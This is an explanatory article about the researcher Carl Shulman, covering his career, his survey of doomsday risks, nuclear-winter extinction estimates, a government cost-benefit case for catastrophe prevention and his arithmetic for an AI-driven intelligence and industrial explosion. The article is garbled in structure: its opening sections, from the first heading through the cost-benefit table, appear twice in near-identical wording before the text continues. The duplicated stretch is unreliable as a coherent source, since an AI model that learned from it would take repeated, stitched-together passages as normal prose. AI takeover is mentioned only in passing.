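# Carl Shulman on the intelligence explosion, AI takeover and digital minds

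## Who is Carl Shulman, and why does he work on catastrophic risks?

Carl Shulman is a Canadian-American researcher who studies how advanced artificial intelligence could transform the economy, endanger human control of society and create new kinds of minds with moral claims. He has worked on these questions since the 2000s, mostly at small research institutes and as an adviser to funders. He is widely consulted but has published relatively little. He has written some papers, several with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well as a blog and many comments on other people's posts, and has given a few interviews that run for hours.

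Four terms recur in his work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up. Alignment means making an AI system's motives and behaviour fit what its developers and users legitimately intend. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI system or an emulation of a human brain.

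### Career and influence

Shulman earned a philosophy degree at Harvard and went to law school at New York University. He worked at the law firm Reed Smith and the hedge fund Clarium Capital. He then became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an early nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The EA Forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its reference entry, *Carl Shulman*, also lists him as director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, and as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre directed by Bostrom that closed in 2024. In October 2012 he joined the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and he cross-posted to his own blog, Reflective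 Disequilibrium. Much of his thinking is unpublished, and the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* mentions "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts".

By 2016 Shulman was also helping Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, think through which kinds of beings deserve moral concern. In March 2018 it put $5 million into a new fund for him to give away as he saw fit. According to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*, the hypothesis was that Shulman could give away this first $5 million more effectively than the funder could give away its own last $5 million. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

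Holden Karnofsky investigated that 2018 grant. Shulman had advised the organisation Karnofsky helped to run for years before Karnofsky published "The Most Important Century" (2021), an essay series arguing that AI could make this century decisive for humanity. Shulman's influence is easier to trace in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI risk to a wide public. Its figures on embryo selection come from a paper Bostrom and Shulman wrote together. They estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11 points, using genetic predictors far better than any then available.

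Shulman has thought as much about how people should choose causes as about the causes themselves. In 2016 he helped to start donor lotteries among effective altruists. Small donors pool their money, a random draw weighted by contribution picks one of them, and the winner decides where the whole pot goes. On average, each donor directs as much money as they contributed, but only the winner has to do the research, and the larger sum justifies doing it properly. In 2019 the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that people should start by assuming they are very unlikely to live at the most influential time in history. Shulman thought this starting probability was far too low. He argued that people who live early, while the population is small and before extinction or some permanent arrangement limits the options, should expect more influence per person than those who come later.

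### The search for candidates

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 podcast episode, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman what a working day looks like, and Shulman explained how he had settled on AI. He had wanted to be sure he wasn't missing anything that could be the biggest problem in the world, so he went through the major scientific fields, from anthropology and biology to computer science and physics, and looked for the doom story in each. He did the same for the industries that US statistical agencies recognise, added threats from other people's lists, and kept the results in a big spreadsheet. Then he checked each entry against the evidence and the opinion of experts in the field.

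The case for most of the doomsday scenarios Shulman investigated turned out to be weak. He gives the example of news reports suggesting that collapsing bee populations might doom humanity. The collapses were local, and beekeepers could reverse them by breeding more bees. Even losing every honeybee would do limited harm, because the plants they pollinate supply little of human nutrition and farmers could grow other crops on the land. The case was much stronger for nuclear war, biological weapons and AI. People often dismiss AI risk because they assume there must be hundreds of such doomsday stories. Shulman answers that he looked and found very few good ones.

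The other habit he described to Patel is doing the arithmetic early. When people offer vague considerations on both sides of a question, he looks for data and makes a back-of-the-envelope calculation to see which picture of the world is consistent. If someone objects that research meets diminishing returns, he immediately asks how many times output doubles for each doubling of input. Calculations like this led him to expect AI to speed up its own development.

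A list of dangers drawn from existing sciences and industries will miss any that no field has yet described, and the final sorting depends on which experts one believes, and they disagree a great deal. Shulman concedes that his views on AI are contrarian, that he puts the risk higher than the typical AI expert does, and that almost nobody else works with his detailed models. He attributes some of this to academic norms, which often allow researchers to work only on narrow pieces of a big question, and to the lack of any discipline whose job is to assemble the pieces.

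### Why he doubts that nuclear war would end humanity

Nuclear war stayed on Shulman's list of risks. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the second and third is by far greater than the difference between the first and second. Philosophers have argued about that ever since, but Shulman noticed that almost nobody had asked how likely it is that a war would kill everyone.

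For the blog post *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), Shulman asked Luke Oman how likely a nuclear winter was to cause human extinction. Oman had co-authored a 2007 climate study which found that smoke from burning cities could chill the planet and devastate agriculture. For the scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, he put the probability of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He reasoned that humans with stone tools had survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which may have caused a comparable shock to the climate, and that places such as New Zealand would escape the worst effects of a war in the Northern Hemisphere.

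Shulman pressed Oman on this because, with a probability so low, the chance that the model is wrong may matter more than the number it produces. Oman allowed a 20–30% chance that conditions would be materially worse than after Toba in the northern hemisphere, and 1–5% in the southern, which he treated as decisive for human survival. He added that newer work suggested a milder Toba, and that if a milder shock had still nearly wiped out early humans, he would have to raise his estimate of the extinction risk considerably. That estimate is one scientist's guess on a question he had not tried to quantify before, though the two colleagues he consulted also thought the probability very low.

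The estimate holds for the arsenals of the time. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Shulman (2020) considered how much worse a future war could be. The world had over 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War and about 14,000 when he wrote. If the United States and China each spent a tenth of their output on defence, as America did in the 1950s, and put half of that into nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles, and warheads could number in the millions within a decade or so. Rapid growth driven by AI could multiply that again, and an all-out war would probably also involve engineered diseases and drone swarms. Even so, when asked in the same discussion how likely nuclear war alone was to directly cause extinction by 2100, Shulman put the chance well below 0.1%, so he judges work on nuclear risk mainly by the deaths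 and disruption it could avert.

Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley put the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at around 3% in their chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower risk of severe nuclear winter and more successful emergency food measures than some other analysts do, but he still puts the expected death toll of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia in the billions.

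### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many people who work on such risks are longtermists, who care above all about how humanity's long-term future goes. For some of them, the main reason to prevent extinction is that it would stop an enormous number of future people from ever living. Shulman thinks the work can be justified without longtermism. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he argued that the danger to people already alive is alarmingly high and that governments can reduce it at a reasonable price. US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life. By that standard, the death of all Americans would be a loss of about $1.3 quadrillion, according to the programme's notes.

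When the potential loss is that large, even a small probability of it matters. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an asteroid on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in a million centuries. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1.3 quadrillion is an expected loss of $1.3 billion a century, counting only American lives. The United States tracks asteroids and comets, and the interview includes this programme as an example of a government acting sensibly on a remote danger.

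Shulman and Thornley turned the argument into a full calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over the next century. Together these give a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. They estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

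Economists work out a "value of a statistical life" from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range; its main figure is $11.8 million. Shulman and his co-author weigh this value against the cost of a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The costs add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

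| Step | Cautious inputs | Inputs the authors find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation (× 5/9 × 330 million) | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Total before discounting | $1.27 trillion | about $10.8 trillion |
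| Discount rate, over ten years | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Value today | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | about 1.6 | about 20 |

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefits of even the cautious version cover its cost without counting foreigners or people not yet born.

All this depends on the number in the first row, which the authors do not derive. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would stop a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. It seems plausible to me that this threshold is easy to meet.

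## Who is Carl Shulman, and why does he work on catastrophic risks?

Carl Shulman is a Canadian-American researcher who studies how advanced artificial intelligence could transform the economy, endanger human control of society and create new kinds of minds with moral claims. He has worked on these questions since the 2000s, mostly at small research institutes and as an adviser to funders. His published output is modest for someone so widely consulted: some papers (several with the philosopher Nick Bostrom), a blog, many comments on other people's posts, and a few hours-long interviews.

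Four terms recur in his work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up. Alignment means making an AI system's motives and behaviour fit what its developers and users legitimately intend. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI system or an emulation of a human brain.

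### Career and influence

Shulman studied philosophy at Harvard and law at New York University. He worked at the law firm Reed Smith and at Clarium Capital, a hedge fund, and then became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an early nonprofit devoted to the risks of advanced AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The EA Forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its reference entry *Carl Shulman* also lists him as director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, and as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed and that closed in 2024. In October 2012 he joined the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and he cross-posted to his own, Reflective Disequilibrium.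 Much of his thinking is unpublished, and the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* mentions "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts".

His advice has also influenced charitable giving. By 2016 he was helping Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, think through which kinds of beings deserve moral concern. In March 2018 the funder put $5 million into a new fund for him to give away. Its hypothesis, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*, was that Shulman could give away this first $5 million better than the funder could give away its own last $5 million. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

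Holden Karnofsky investigated that 2018 grant. Shulman had advised the organisation Karnofsky helped to run for years before Karnofsky published "The Most Important Century" (2021), an essay series arguing that AI could make this century decisive for humanity. Shulman's influence is easier to trace in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide public. Bostrom took its figures on embryo selection from a paper he wrote with Shulman. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos, using genetic predictors far better than any then available, might raise a child's IQ by between 11 and 12 points.

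Shulman has thought a lot about how people should choose causes. In 2016 he helped to start donor lotteries among effective altruists. Small donors pool their money, a random draw weighted by contribution picks one of them, and the winner decides where all the money goes. Each donor directs the same amount on average, but only the winner has to do the research, and the larger sum justifies doing it carefully. In 2019 the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that people should start by assuming they are very unlikely to be living at the most influential time in history. Shulman put the starting probability much higher, because he thought people who live early, while the population is small and before extinction or some permanent arrangement has closed off the options, should expect more influence per person than those who come later.

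### The search for candidates

In June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* what a working day looks like, and Shulman explained how he had settled on AI. He had wanted to be sure he wasn't missing anything that could be the biggest problem in the world. So he went through the major scientific fields, from anthropology and biology to computer science and physics, and looked for the doom story associated with each. He did the same for the industries that US statistical agencies recognise, added lists of threats that other people had drawn up, and kept the results in a spreadsheet. Then he checked each entry against the evidence and expert opinion.

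Most of the doomsday scenarios Shulman examined turned out to be weak. News reports had suggested, for example, that collapsing bee populations might doom humanity, but the collapses were local and beekeepers could reverse them by breeding more bees. Even the loss of every honeybee would do limited harm, because the plants they pollinate supply little of human nutrition and farmers could grow other crops on the land. The case was much stronger for a few risks, namely nuclear war, biological weapons and AI. Because he looked and found very few credible scenarios, Shulman rejects the argument that AI risk can be dismissed as one of hundreds of such stories.

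He also told Patel that he makes a habit of doing the arithmetic early. When people offer vague considerations on both sides of a question, he looks for data and makes a back-of-the-envelope calculation to see which picture of the world is consistent. If someone objects that research meets diminishing returns, he immediately asks how the doublings of output compare with the doublings of input. His expectation that AI will speed up its own development rests on calculations like this.

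A list of dangers drawn from existing sciences and industries will miss any that no field has yet described. The final sorting also depends on which experts one believes, and they disagree a great deal. Shulman concedes that his views on AI are contrarian, that he puts the risk higher than the typical AI expert does, and that almost nobody else works with his detailed models. He attributes some of this to the way academics divide their labour. Their norms often allow them to work only on narrow pieces of a big question, and no discipline is responsible for assembling the pieces.

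### Why he doubts that nuclear war would end humanity

Shulman kept nuclear war on his list of catastrophic risks, though he does not expect it to kill everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the second and third is far greater than the difference between the first and second. Philosophers have discussed the ethics of this example at length, but Shulman noticed that almost nobody had asked how likely the third outcome is.

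For the blog post *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), Shulman asked Luke Oman how likely a nuclear winter was to cause human extinction. Oman had co-written a 2007 climate study in which smoke from a simulated nuclear war chilled the planet and devastated agriculture. For the scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, he estimated a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He reasoned that humans had survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which may have given the climate a comparable shock, and that places such as New Zealand would escape the worst effects of a war in the Northern Hemisphere.

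Shulman pressed Oman on this estimate because, with a probability so low, the chance that the model is wrong may matter more than the number it produces. Oman allowed a 20–30% chance that conditions would be materially worse than after Toba in the northern hemisphere, and a 1–5% chance in the southern, which he treated as critical to human survival. He added that newer work suggested a milder Toba, and that if a milder shock had still brought early humans close to extinction, he would have to raise his estimate of the extinction risk considerably. The estimate is one scientist's guess on a question he had not tried to quantify before, though the two colleagues who answered his enquiry also thought the probability very low.

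The estimate holds for the arsenals of the time. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, considered how much larger they could become. The world held over 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War, against about 14,000 when he wrote. If the United States and China spent a tenth of their output on defence, as America did in the 1950s, and put half of it into nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. Within a decade or so, the warheads could number in the millions. Rapid growth driven by AI could multiply that number again, and an all-out war would also be more likely to involve engineered diseases and drone swarms. Even so, when another reader asked for the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100, Shulman put the direct risk so far below 0.1% that he judges work on nuclear weapons mainly by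 the deaths and disruption it could avert.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley put the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at around 3%. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower risk of severe nuclear winter and more successful emergency food measures than some other analysts do, but he still puts the expected death toll of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia in the billions.

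### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman thinks the danger to people already alive is reason enough to work on preventing catastrophes. Many people who do this work are longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, and some of them want to prevent extinction mainly because of the enormous number of people who would otherwise never live. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Shulman argued that the danger to people alive today is alarmingly high and that governments can reduce it at a reasonable price. The episode's notes start from the fact that US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, which makes the death of all Americans a loss of about $1.3 quadrillion.

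When the potential loss is that large, even a small probability of it matters. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in a million centuries. Counting only American lives, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1.3 quadrillion is an expected loss of $1.3 billion a century. The United States tracks asteroids and comets, and Shulman cites this as an example of a government acting sensibly on a remote danger.

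Shulman and Thornley turned the argument into a full calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their risk figures for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

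Economists estimate the "value of a statistical life" from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range; its main figure is $11.8 million. Shulman and his co-author compare this value with the cost of a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The items add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

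| Step | Cautious inputs | Inputs the authors find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation (× 5/9 × 330 million) | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Total before discounting | $1.27 trillion | about $10.8 trillion |
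| Discount rate, over ten years | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Value today | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | about 1.6 | about 20 |

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so even the cautious version is worth its cost without counting foreigners or people not yet born.

The whole calculation depends on the first row, which the authors do not derive. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would stop a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious inputs, the programme breaks even at about one in 1,600, which leaves little room for error. A reader who thinks the risk is a tenth of Ord's figures would have to believe that the programme removes a third of it.

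For people who distrust forecasts of unprecedented events, Shulman and Thornley offer an argument based only on COVID-19. One estimate puts the pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the annual risk is roughly 1%, and cutting it by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures on their list cost slightly less than that. The $16 trillion figure may understate the benefit, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million. This argument doesn't support spending to reduce the risks from AI or nuclear weapons, but that spending is only about $20 billion of the total.

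The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) raise a different problem. A society that faces several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, because the projects affect one another's value and draw on the same income. This would matter for a very large programme, but it hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's, which would cost $40 billion a year, a little over a tenth of one percent of American output. They also price it as a single package.

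Longtermists might make the opposite complaint, that the test justifies too little spending. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government which treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They also think the extra spending would reduce risk only slightly, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each further measure makes the others less valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen gets loose and, if it does, a 10% chance that it ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either factor removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. For measures that do little for living people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, they think governments should spend what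 citizens are willing to give. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

None of this will lead to much spending if nobody in office thinks about the danger, and Shulman and Thornley admit that politicians have little incentive to raise it. Shulman kept quiet for years about the details of an intelligence explosion and an AI takeover. He told Patel he had feared that some people would see only the military competition and overlook the danger to everyone. By 2023 he thought that very capable AI was close and that governments could not set common safety rules for something they did not understand. He grants that *Superintelligence* and similar efforts probably sped AI up, but he credits them with drawing people into alignment research and doubts that they did harm on balance. He does not oppose technology in general, and thinks people are unreasonably hostile to nuclear power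 and genetically modified crops, but he names bioweapons and AGI capable of destroying civilisation as two exceptions.

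## Why does he expect AI to speed up research and the economy so sharply?

Shulman's case begins with computer chips. They improved quickly for decades, but the industry needed ever more people to maintain that pace, and some observers conclude that progress will eventually stop. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first half of the 2023 interview, Shulman compared how much harder the research had become with what it had produced.

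He took his figures from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Over the period it covers, the computing power that a dollar buys rose a millionfold, while the labour and investment behind the improvements grew 18-fold. A millionfold rise is about 20 doublings, because 2^20 is just over a million, and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2. So each doubling of research effort produced more than four doublings of computing power per dollar.

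While people do the research, returns like these don't cause runaway growth, because cheaper chips don't produce more engineers. Once AI can do the engineers' work, twice the computing power can run twice as many AI engineers. The doubled workforce can then double computing power several more times. One of those doublings offsets the growing difficulty of the research, and the rest speed up the process.

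### The arithmetic of a software explosion

Shulman expects better software to improve AI before better chips do. A better algorithm can run immediately on every chip a company already owns, whereas a new design helps only with chips made afterwards, and the first of those take months to arrive. Researchers combine both kinds of progress in a measure called effective compute, in which doubling the software's efficiency is equivalent to doubling the computing power.

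Shulman told Patel that software was doubling effective compute about every eight months, and that each further doubling might take 25 to 35% more work than the one before. If AI does all of that work, every doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. The second doubling then takes 0.625 (1.25 ÷ 2) to 0.675 (1.35 ÷ 2) times as long as the first, and the time for each later doubling shrinks by the same factor. The last column of the table shows what happens if the work grows much faster than he assumes.

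| Doubling of software efficiency | 25% more work each time | 35% more work each time | 120% more work each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 months | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Second | 5.0 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| Third | 3.1 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| Fifth | 1.2 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Total, however many doublings follow | about 21 months | about 25 months | no upper limit |

The totals come from the formula for a geometric series: 8 ÷ (1 − 0.625) is about 21 and 8 ÷ (1 − 0.675) is about 25. Taken literally, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about two years, so something has to stop the process. If each doubling takes more than twice the work of the last, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

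The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research and that labour is the only constraint on it. Shulman doesn't claim that either is exactly true. He expects physical limits to end software gains on any given stock of hardware, but only after those gains have become very large. By then, a computing cluster built for a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds.

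David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he disputes, among other things, Bostrom's claim that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. The effort actually grew enormously, so the criticism of Bostrom is fair, but Shulman's calculation already includes the 18-fold growth in effort. Thorstad's other point, that AI systems improved much more slowly than hardware, is a stronger objection to Shulman because there is less evidence on software.

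For software, Shulman relies on work by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, in which the number of people driving the advances took several years to double, while the effective compute they produced doubled in less time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled in under a year, but it based this mainly on tests of image recognition. Shulman concedes that some of this progress depends on hardware, because more chips allow more experiments and some techniques only help in very large models. If so, extra researchers without extra chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

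### How much help is enough

Shulman expects the loop to start when AI contributes about as much as the human researchers do, raising their productivity by 50 to 100%. The software doubling time might then fall from eight months to four, and the resulting better AI would provide a bigger boost the next time. Slight help from AI wouldn't be enough. He compares it to the fax machine, which may have raised office productivity by 0.1% but didn't cause explosive progress in Xerox's own research.

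AI can reach that threshold well before it matches people at everything. It is cheap to run, so a company can have it attempt a small problem thousands of times and use the most common answer. It can also write and check millions of practice problems for its successors, which no company would pay people to do. Shulman thinks the intelligence explosion will already be far along by the time AI equals good human researchers in every respect. The world's factories make tens of millions of advanced chips a year. If each chip did the work of 40 people, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

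Patel objected that a handful of exceptional people, such as OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, may account for most of the breakthroughs, so automating everyone else's tasks would gain little. Shulman saw a lot of truth in this. Researchers at leading labs had told him that AI didn't help much with their core work, though it saved them time on code outside their speciality. But he replied that machine learning is an experimental field that involves a great deal of engineering, and that AI can do some useful jobs on a scale nobody would attempt by hand. The stronger the bottlenecks, the more of the speed-up comes only once AI can do the whole job.

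### When he expected it

In the 2000s Shulman expected AGI around the middle of the century. He assumed that if programmers failed to find the right algorithms, neuroscientists would eventually work them out from the brain.

The usual argument for AGI by then was that computers would soon match the brain's processing power and that suitable software would follow within two decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. In *Why early singularities are softer*, his account of their talk, Sandberg (2010) points out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He and Shulman concluded that if AI arrives early, it will need nearly all the hardware its makers can afford, and the explosion will at first go no faster than hardware improves. If difficult software delays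 AI for decades, cheap hardware will pile up in the meantime, so the first AI could run in a vast number of copies and the explosion would be sudden.

Shulman's 2023 view doesn't fit neatly into either case, because he expects AI fairly soon, on the most expensive computers anyone can build, but still expects a rapid explosion. He now expects AI to keep doubling the efficiency of its own software, so a fixed stock of chips no longer determines how fast AI improves.

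By 2023 he had also moved much of his probability for AGI to the following ten years. He treats the compute needed for AGI as an unknown number between two extremes. It is almost certainly more than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute, or the AI pioneers of the 1950s would have succeeded. It should be less than evolution used to produce human brains by brute force. With no better information, he spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between.

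The chance of success in any year then depends on how fast developers move through that range. Epoch AI's data on training compute cover more than 20 orders of magnitude of growth since 1952. Slightly more than half of that growth came before 2010, and the rest came about four times as fast. Shulman thought the current boom might cover half of the remaining range within about ten years, so he put about half of his probability on that period. The boom can't last, because companies can redirect existing chip factories, money and physicists into AI only once. If $100 billion training runs don't produce AGI, progress slows to the pace of general economic growth.

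An even spread over orders of magnitude expresses ignorance, and choosing different extremes would give a different date. Shulman's ten years run until 2033. Other people's forecasts have shifted back and forth in the meantime. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts came to expect a longer wait, and that the mood reversed within months.

### What brains suggest about scale

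One of Shulman's reasons for thinking that more compute would produce intelligence came from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who has described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, like a bigger AI model, and humans have a much longer childhood in which to learn, like a longer training run.

Shulman argues that most animals didn't evolve longer periods of learning, despite the benefits of scale, because most of them would die before they could use what they learned. Suppose a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying every three months. If its childhood lasts 30 months, only about one in a thousand will survive it. Humans could benefit from a long childhood because they were large and long-lived, and because language and technology gave them more to learn from one another. An AI developer doesn't face the same steep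 penalty for longer learning, since doubling the length of a training run roughly doubles its cost.

Shulman and Bostrom examined a weakness in arguments of this kind in their paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* Evolution produced intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers can produce it too. But anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so our existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. They concluded that the argument still holds in a probabilistic form, partly because clever animals evolved more than once. Octopuses, which Shulman mentioned to Patel, are very distant relatives of ours. If the improbable step was the first cell or the first brain, engineers can skip it.

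### From data centres to factories

Shulman finds that many people can imagine very clever software but not what it would change outside the data centre. In his scenario, manual labour is in short supply at first. Manufacturers make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but there are billions of people. An AI could watch through a smartphone on a headset and tell an unskilled worker exactly what to do, and office workers who had lost their jobs could move into construction and manufacturing.

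Those workers would build robots, starting in converted car plants. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year. At about 1.5 tonnes each, that is 90 million tonnes of machinery, the same mass as a billion 90-kilogram robots. Shulman cites the precedent of the Second World War, when American industry converted to military production over several years.

After that, the pace depends on how long robots and factories take to double their own numbers. Companies now spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. To double everything in one year, they would have to recover that cost in one year, which raises capital costs about tenfold. Shulman thinks mass production, better designs and the removal of human salaries could cut costs by at least as much. He concludes that the stock of robots could double in less than a year, and later in a matter of months. Some cyanobacteria double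 in a day on sunlight alone, so much faster copying is possible.

This is the least tested part of the argument. The two tenfold factors are rough guesses that happen to cancel, and any mine or power station that takes three years to build would delay the whole system. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise estimates. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he puts human energy use at around 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the Earth at around 2 × 10^17. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would allow energy use to grow a thousandfold, or ten doublings. Even at one doubling every two years, that would take 20 years.

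### Why most economists disagree

Rob Wiblin, who conducted that interview, objected that growth in rich economies has been flat or falling even though computers have improved for decades. Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks. The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as it did when people calculated by hand, but extra arithmetic adds little value when everything else stays the same. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that fraction to approach one or more as AI becomes able to replace workers outright, because doubling a population and its equipment roughly doubles its output.

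Wiblin also suggested that extra intelligence may bring sharply declining returns. Shulman grants that an economy a trillion times larger might extend weather forecasts by only a week or so. But his argument depends only on having a great many copies of AI that is as good as the best human workers.

Shulman doubts some economists' prediction that people will keep paying for a human touch. He gives the example of a robot nanny that is available day and night, has learned from millions of children and never loses its temper. He thinks few parents would work long hours looking after someone else's child to pay for worse care of their own.

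Local opposition and planning law could slow construction, as they do in San Francisco. Shulman replies that only a few places need to allow it. If the United States refused to build and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by agreeing, he expects the Emirates to agree and the holdouts to feel pressure. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a broader version of the objection in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Shulman's reply works better for a factory in the desert than for a hospital or a court, where the existing institution has to change.

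### What the evidence shows so far

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, developed Shulman's early work into a full model in 2023, with Shulman as an adviser. Readers can enter their own figures for the speed of software progress and the returns to further work. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden later estimated that, if AI had fully automated AI research, a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, which leaves a substantial chance of a milder outcome.

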